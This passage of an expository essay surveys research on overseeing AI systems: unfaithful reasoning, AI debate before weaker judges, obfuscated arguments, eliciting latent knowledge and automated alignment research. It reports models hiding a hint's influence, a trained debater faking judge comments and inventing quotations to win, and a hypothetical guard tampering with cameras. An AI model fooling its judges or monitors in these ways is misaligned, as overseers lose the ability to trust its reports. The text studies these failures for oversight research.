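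A larger study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models that anyone can download. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in its final answer in 0.5 per cent, in both in about 32 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. These figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025, because the two studies used different models and may have counted different things as an acknowledgement.

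The test also checks only for the influence of hints that experimenters planted. A model's training may have given it many other habits that nobody has thought to test, so a model that mentions every planted hint could still leave out other influences on its answer.

How much unfaithfulness matters depends on whether people can check the reasoning for themselves. Suppose a model gets the factors of 8051 from a hint, but its explanation is that it used the identity 8051 = 90² − 7². That account of how it found them is false, but the identity is true and anyone can check it, so the text still justifies the answer. Fok and Weld similarly argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. But if a model takes a diagnosis of pneumonia from another doctor's guess in the notes and generates a plausible argument for it, a patient cannot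 confirm the argument and may mistake it for an independent second opinion.

### How people respond to visible reasoning

Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning may encourage people to treat a model as a thinker whose judgement can replace their own, because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" are familiar signs of human thought. They think people defer when they also believe that the model knows more than they do, since people often ignore advice from other humans. In an earlier study of clinicians that they cite, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

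They infer that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their paper includes no experiment, and this advice seems too broad. They cite experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues in which laypeople relied too much on wrong advice that came with explanations, but experienced doctors were more resistant. A doctor who knows the subject can use a model's reasons to find its mistake, but not if those reasons are hidden.

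The format of the reasoning may matter too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote in six formats for problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. They used only problems that the model had answered correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the texts. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also mistook correct reasoning for wrong more often, and reported high trust but little willingness to check. A tidy layout seems to have made the text look easier to check than it was. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results may not apply to mistakes that a model has learned to make convincing,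 like those in Wen's experiment.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people could catch real mistakes made by DeepSeek's R1. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Most of the participants could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight of R1's answers, four of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers. The table shows the results, with the acceptance of wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

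| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong. Their figures do not support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the full reasoning judged just as accurately as people who saw both sides, and the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points in both groups. The differences between groups could also easily be due to chance. The best groups were 7 points more accurate than the group that saw only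 answers, but with about 200 judgements in each group, the margin of error is about 10 points.

If the rates are roughly right, the full reasoning made people accept more right answers, and the two-sided arguments made them reject more wrong ones. Which is better would depend on how often the model is right. If it were right 80 per cent of the time, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge 70 per cent of the answers correctly with the full reasoning and 65 per cent with the two-sided arguments. They could score 80 per cent by accepting every answer. If the model were right only 20 per cent of the time, they would judge 51 per cent correctly with the full reasoning and 56 per cent with the two-sided arguments.

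Palod and colleagues also asked people whether they thought they could solve each problem. The model's own reasoning, or a summary of it, seemed to help most when people were familiar with the problem, and the two-sided arguments seemed to help most when they were not. This is modest evidence that objections can help people who could not have come up with them. But a single model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for and against each answer, so people learned of a flaw only if that model found it.

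## Debate between AI systems before a less capable judge

A model that writes both the case for an answer and the case against it has no incentive to search hard for a flaw. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the two sides to separate AI systems and rewarding only the winner. The goal was to let people train systems on questions they could not answer themselves, including ones where they could not judge a proposed answer. Debate is one form of *scalable oversight*, a term for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided.

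### The game

Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which debater gave more true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training adjusts both debaters to win more often. Training is meant to teach the system to open with an answer it can defend, so that nobody has to hold the debates afterward.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising someone who is choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each debater picks the most damaging reply available. The debate follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if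 both debaters choose well, its result shows which answer the whole tree supports.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from it until the game ends, and then count the score. As with move 37, however, one game is strong evidence about one move only if both players are close to perfect, and debate has the same weakness. Their proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this is true.

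### A sum of a million numbers

In some debates it is provably true. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes, but adding up a list is simpler and works the same way. Suppose Alice states the sum of a million numbers and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can look up any number on the list and add two numbers, but doesn't have time to add a million.

Alice has to state the sum of the first half of the list and the sum of the second half. The judge checks that the two add up to her total. Bob then says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left. This takes 20 rounds, because halving a list of up to 1,048,576 (2²⁰) numbers 20 times leaves one. The judge looks up the remaining number in the list, and Alice wins if it matches what she said.

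A list of eight numbers takes three rounds. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 8, 2 and 6, which add up to 40, and Alice says the total is 41.

| Round | Alice's claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All eight add up to 41 | 21 + 20 | the last four |
| 2 | The last four add up to 20 | 11 + 9 | the last two |
| 3 | The last two add up to 9 | 2 + 7 | the last number |

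The judge looks up the last number, finds a 6 where Alice said 7, and gives Bob the win. Alice could have hidden the error somewhere else, but she could not have removed it, because if a total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too. If she had started with the correct total, 40, and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no error to find.

With a million numbers, the judge does 20 additions and looks up one number, instead of 999,999 additions. The judge needs to understand why an error must survive every split, but does not need to know the sum. Bob, however, has to know the sum of each half. If just one number were misstated and he could only guess at each split which half contained it, he would find it about one time in a million.

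### What a limited judge could decide

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the advantage precise. Let the judge be a procedure H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, H can settle the problems in P. If one system also supplies a certificate x, such as the factors of 8051, H can settle the problems in the larger class NP, where the answer to a question q is yes exactly when some x makes H(q, x) true.

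An opponent adds another layer. Alice now needs a statement x that survives every possible reply y. If the debaters keep alternating, the answer is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) is true.

Alice can win the debate if she has an opening statement after which she can answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, so that the judge ends up on her side. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems of this form are exactly those in PSPACE, which are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues therefore prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer.

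The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. Real debaters can miss the winning reply, and real judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that human judges may defer too readily to a system they think knows more than they do. A debater trained to win will exploit these tendencies if it can.

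### When the judge cannot see the text

An experiment on debate needs debaters with an advantage over the judge, and known correct answers against which to score the judge's verdicts. Few AI systems reasoned better than people in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who knew more than the judge instead. In their test, the judge was a small program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters argued for different digits and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it chose the honest debater's digit 88.9 per cent of the time.

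Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of handicap with language models. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it without seeing the story. Debaters could quote from it, and a program marked the quotations that really appeared there. In the alternative, *consultancy*, one adviser argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. The judges were language models and 21 people whom the researchers had selected and trained. Their accuracy was:

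| | AI judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 drafts of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants, as Wen's experiment would suggest, but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. The extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

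These are the best results anyone has reported for debate with human judges, and they depend heavily on the marked quotations. A genuine quotation can mislead, but the opponent can answer it with another, and the judge knows that both are in the story. The debaters may have helped mostly by finding the relevant passages, since an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5 per cent of the time without any debate. Finding passages helps a judge who lacks the text, but it may not help one who has all the evidence and isn't able to see what follows from it.

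Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate both when the judge lacked information and when it lacked ability. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, everyone had the same information, but the judge was often a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Judges who answer the question by themselves are a better comparison. Debate clearly improved on their results when the judge could not see the article, but gave a small advantage or none on the other tasks.

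Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. Judges found a model arguing alone equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones.

### When the judge can see everything

By 2026 the debaters were much stronger, and researchers could create a real difference in ability by pairing them with older or smaller judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five such pairs on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. In one pair, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles alone, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent. One copy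 of the stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy assessed it and argued for or against it accordingly, and the judge ruled on the solution. The researchers hid nothing from the judge and did not require either copy to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

Hearing the critic as well as the proposer, rather than the proposer alone, raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

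Elasky and colleagues found that pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory of explanations. An input on which a program gives the wrong output is a certificate that the program is wrong, but a critic who offers one helps only if the judge runs the program.

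Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first message. Judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals. The long exchanges that make debate powerful in theory were unnecessary for these tasks.

People have also judged debates in which no text was hidden from them, with less impressive results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

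Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. The gain is statistically significant, but the margin of error on the final figure is about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Consultancy left accuracy about the same, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. This is consistent with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which found that a model talking with people of low confidence persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods.

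The difference from Khan's 88 per cent is probably partly due to the quotations, though the questions and the judges also differed. Carro's participants had no source to consult when the debaters disagreed about a fact. Like Goldman's novice with two rival experts, they had only one system's word against the other's.

When Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of several people after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. In a larger group that had read debates, 75 per cent of those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3 per cent of the whole group. Only about a quarter of participants were that confident, so relying only on them would leave most questions undecided.

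Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model from Google, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In contrast, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, found that AI judges were more accurate than human judges with debate, at 78.5 per cent against 70.1 per cent. Those AI judges imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs. Whether people or models make better judges seems to depend on the subject and on which models take part.

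### Training debaters to win

In all these experiments the debaters had only been told to argue. The 2018 proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts, which gives them a reason to discover the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. A model playing Alice wrote a solution, and a weaker judge, which did not change during training, decided whether the final answer was correct. In one version Alice worked alone. In the other, the same model also played Bob, who argued that the solution was wrong and earned whatever reward Alice lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

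When Alice worked alone, she soon learned to fool the judge, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained fake comments from the judge or Bob. When Bob took part, this behaviour did not appear, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with Bob, compared with 72.6 per cent alone and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded her directly for right answers.

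The peak is only two points higher, but Alice stayed near it with Bob and fell away from it without him. That matters because a developer who has no right answers to measure against cannot tell when to stop training. (Whether the result extends to tasks without ground truth is another question.)

The debaters did not become honest, however. In early trials Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer texts, so the researchers had to limit him to 150 words. They usually instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, since he earned more reward by objecting. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply made that judge more accurate, even though she replied with capital letters and accusations.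 The judge was protected because each debater gained from exposing the other, which works only if the judge can still recognise an exposure.

Judging a debate is likely to get harder as the debaters improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated supervision as a contest between unequal players and measured how well models of different strengths did on each side. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if people bridged it in steps, using each trusted model to check a somewhat stronger one, which then became the next checker. The estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden killers), 10.0 per cent for detecting a weakness planted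 in computer code, and 9.4 per cent for a wargame. All four rates were lower for stronger systems. These are extrapolations from simple games, but even the highest rate would be far too low for a decision where one failure could be disastrous.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the debate about the sum, Bob won because he could work out which half was wrong. A debater can't always find the mistake. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates they had held between people, mostly about physics questions with surprising answers. A dishonest debater could break a false claim into so many difficult steps that the opponent knew there must be a mistake but could not say where. This is called the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

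Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate debate with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8051 is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to 8050 into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of 8051. Bob knows that 83 is a factor, so he picks the range containing it, and a few rounds later Alice has to defend the claim that 83 doesn't divide 8051.

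Bob can also know that 8051 is not prime without knowing any factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if 8051 were prime, 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8051, but the remainder is 2,274. Computers can run tests of this type quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but no known method can factor a well-chosen number of that size in a reasonable time. If Alice claims that such a number is prime, both debaters can know she is lying, but Bob cannot say which range contains a factor, so he has to guess and will almost certainly lose.

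The judge cannot simply believe Bob when he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Here Bob could show the judge the remainder, but most subjects have no such test. Making the debaters more capable does not help either, because if both improve equally, Alice can choose harder steps.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recommends having judges state probabilities, so that a confusing debate can end with low confidence instead of a wrong verdict. This prevents some errors, but a dishonest debater who expects to lose could still avoid a verdict by confusing the judge.

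Another approach is to make the debaters write everything out. The 2018 theorem also assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially long calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to produce the entire argument in a form that people could check. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

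### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

The 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the short debates but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a human to judge. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability was, and she loses the same amount if she gets the direction wrong.

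Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, which implies that the whole argument fails. Bob no longer has to find the false step. Instead, to win much, Alice has to find a step where his estimate is badly wrong. She will probably choose a true step, where his estimate is only one percentage point too low, so she earns almost nothing.

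The difficulty is that Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument, by suggesting that each of its 100 steps has a small chance of being false. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probability of each step. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

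Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If 200 of 300 studies are favourable, 50 of those 200 would have to be unfavourable instead to remove the majority. If those 50 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being among them, and the majority is certain to disappear. The argument is therefore 4-stable, because 1 = 4 × 1/4. A chain of 100 steps, by contrast, fails if any step does. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 1 in 100 chance of being the wrong one and the conclusion is certain to fail, so the chain is 100-stable.

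The main theorem compares what an honest Alice can earn with what a dishonest one can. If an argument has d levels of splitting and Alice can answer every question that arises in it, she earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest. Against a suitable Bob, an Alice who is right on a share s of the questions earns at most s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Bob can reduce the margin η by doing more computation, and it must be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for honesty to be Alice's better strategy. With three levels, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is 1/256 for the drug argument's value of ρ, but 1/100,000,000 for the chain's. The theorem's bound on Bob's work grows as 1/η², which makes the chain impractical. The bound also grows about eightfold with each extra claim at a level, so Alice can split an argument into only a few parts at a time.

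If an argument is unstable, or if Alice cannot answer all the smaller questions, the judge may reject a true claim. But a dishonest Alice still gains almost nothing. The protocol also assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly and that training brings both debaters close to their best strategies, which nobody can guarantee. Three of the researchers found that an earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and they published a corrected version in July 2026.

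Stability is a reasonable requirement for arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in medicine or law. Most mathematical proofs are not stable, because one false step is enough to invalidate them. Alpöge's proof has an enormous number of steps and needs every one, so it is very poorly suited to this kind of debate. Lean can handle such a proof well because its kernel checks every step rather than a selected few. Where no such kernel exists, a long argument that depends on every step may be impossible to check by any of these methods.

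### Solutions written for a weaker checker

A judge would need less help if systems wrote answers that were easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write such answers to school mathematics problems. Elasky and colleagues describe the method as a game between *provers*, which write solutions, and a small *verifier*, which learns to tell whether they are correct. A helpful prover earns rewards when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a sneaky prover earns them when the verifier accepts its wrong ones. The verifier then trains on the sneaky prover's work, and the cycle repeats.

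As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the small verifier, not people, had judged solutions during training. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to follow, but such a model solved more problems than the helpful prover. The helpful prover's loss of accuracy may be acceptable where an unnoticed wrong answer is worse than no answer. But people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method protects them only if they know whether a prover is helpful or sneaky. The method also requires the right answers to school mathematics problems during training, whereas debate was meant to work without known answers.

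### What the judge comes to know

When Alice loses the debate about the eight numbers, the judge has seen that she called the last number 7 when it was 6. This doesn't show that her total was wrong, because she could have started from the right total and made a mistake while splitting it. To conclude that the total is wrong, the judge has to assume that Alice would have defended a correct total successfully. If she wins, the judge has to assume that Bob would have found any error. Either way, the verdict depends partly on what the judge believes about the debaters' skill and motives. The judge is still deferring to them in Hardwig's sense, though with better grounds than for trusting a single adviser.

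Some debates give the judge evidence that the judge can check directly. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can run the program and see it fail without trusting the critic. The judge then knows that the program is wrong and has at least part of the reason. No single input can show that a program is correct. Debate is therefore better at producing proof the judge can check when an answer is wrong than when it is right, and a judge who accepts an answer usually does so because an able opponent failed to refute it.

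A judge can also settle a dispute without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference: left adjoints are unique, forgetful functors are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, so the free functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can see that the conclusion follows. That may be enough to identify the honest debater, but the judge will not have learned why the theorem is true. Irving and colleagues worry that people may not be very good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand, and that some sound arguments depend on ways of reasoning that no judge would yet accept.

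Carro and colleagues came close to testing whether judges had understood the reasons well enough to use them in a new case. After a debate about one claim, they asked some participants about a different claim on the same topic. Of these participants, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, compared with 57.6 per cent of those asked about the debated claim. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the 95 per cent interval for the new claims runs from 49 to 67 per cent, so these participants may have been guessing. Even a clear improvement would not have shown that they understood the reasons, because someone could have answered the second question just by learning from the debate that supersonic airliners once existed, without following either side's argument. A stricter test, similar to the one Schut and colleagues gave the chess grandmasters, would require judges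 to find the same kind of mistake in a new argument with no debater to point it out.

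## AI systems that do alignment research

*Alignment research* studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI companies have started to give some of this work to AI systems, because human researchers are few and the research may have to keep pace with rapid progress in AI. The results are unusually hard to judge because they concern whether AI systems can be trusted, and they may come from a system with more expertise than the people reading them. In the experiments on debate, researchers could score the judges because they knew the right answers. Nobody knows how a system more capable than today's will behave, and people who wrongly conclude that it is safe may discover the mistake only after they start using it.

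### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a story about a vault. An AI system guards a diamond by operating sensors and machinery in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a human, and carries it out.

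Some sequences of actions produce a reassuring video of the diamond on its pedestal by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, and the owner cannot tell these from sequences that keep the diamond safe. Adding more cameras may not help for long, because a capable enough system could find a way to fool them all.

The predictor's internal calculations must have reflected the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train another component, the *reporter*, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An owner who got a truthful "no" could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

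The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and reward it for matching their answers. Two very different reporters would earn that reward. A *direct translator* finds where the predictor has located the diamond and puts that into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and answers with that.

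| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief visibly takes it | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters, the human simulator and the honest direct translator, give different answers only about the perfect fake, which people cannot label correctly because it fools them. Training on human judgements therefore gives both reporters the same score and does not select for the honest one. If people make mistakes in labelling, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if they label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,950.

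A long record of correct answers does not establish that a new answer is correct either. The 3/n bound on a program's error rate covers only cases like the ones people tested, and none of those contained a trick the testers could not see through. People could stage some thefts themselves and label them correctly however good the video looked, but only with tricks they can think of and carry out. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to enrich the training data and argue that none solves the problem.

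"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" shows that this kind of training could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. The paper counts a training method as inadequate if any conceivable case would defeat it. It also calls it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

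After publishing *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the non-profit Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one idea that received an honourable mention. The idea starts from two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But a reporter that answered "yes" in one world and "yes, it is" in the other would also pass, even though one answer would be false.

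### Weak teachers and strong students

Whether a trained system copies its teachers' mistakes is partly a question for experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it at OpenAI by letting a weak language model stand in for the human. They trained the weak model on right answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on the right answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure was

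performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on right answers − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the strong model could reach 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of it.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a far weaker model. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when its training also encouraged confident predictions. So GPT-4 often avoided its teacher's mistakes. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers align their models.

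Burns and colleagues give two reasons the real problem may be harder than in their experiments. First, their strong models may not have already learned how weaker models err. A future system will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, which may make it easier for it to imitate human mistakes and become the human simulator. Second, GPT-4 learned from text written by people, which already included examples of human-level performance on these tasks. No such examples may exist for tasks beyond human ability.

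*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived mathematical limits on the method, which come mainly from the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective. A strong student that trains too long on the weak teacher's labels starts to learn the teacher's mistakes.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how Anthropic then gave the problem to AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on four of the best existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small models. It also reports that copies of Claude recovered 97 per cent after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results disappeared in production.

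People learned of that disappointment because they could measure the outcome. Calculating the performance gap also requires the right answers, so nobody could compute it for a task on which a system had surpassed every human. The agents had shown only that they could raise a score that people already knew how to check.

### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), obeying disguised harmful requests, and inventing claims that a source does not support. They chose these failures partly because public tests for them already exist, and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

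For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, choose a method, and write a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others to build on.

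On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent safe answers scores 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. A method also failed if the model became worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but this check was lenient because it rejected only drops too large to be due to chance.

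The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. For each failure, their leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods they chose also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and made models safer in most comparisons under Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results are good evidence that the agents changed how the models behaved and did not just find ways to pass particular tests. When agents aimed at only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

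For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results, though every agent had read the published literature.

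Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was hardly fair. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, so any passing method with a positive score would have beaten them. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better. The comparison mostly shows that an agent that costs about $4 an hour can try far more ideas than a person who costs $150 an hour.

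Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on the ten failures to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The agent had been trying to raise the score on the same Petri audit that produced this figure, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour that the audit does not cover.

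### Measuring a system that cheats

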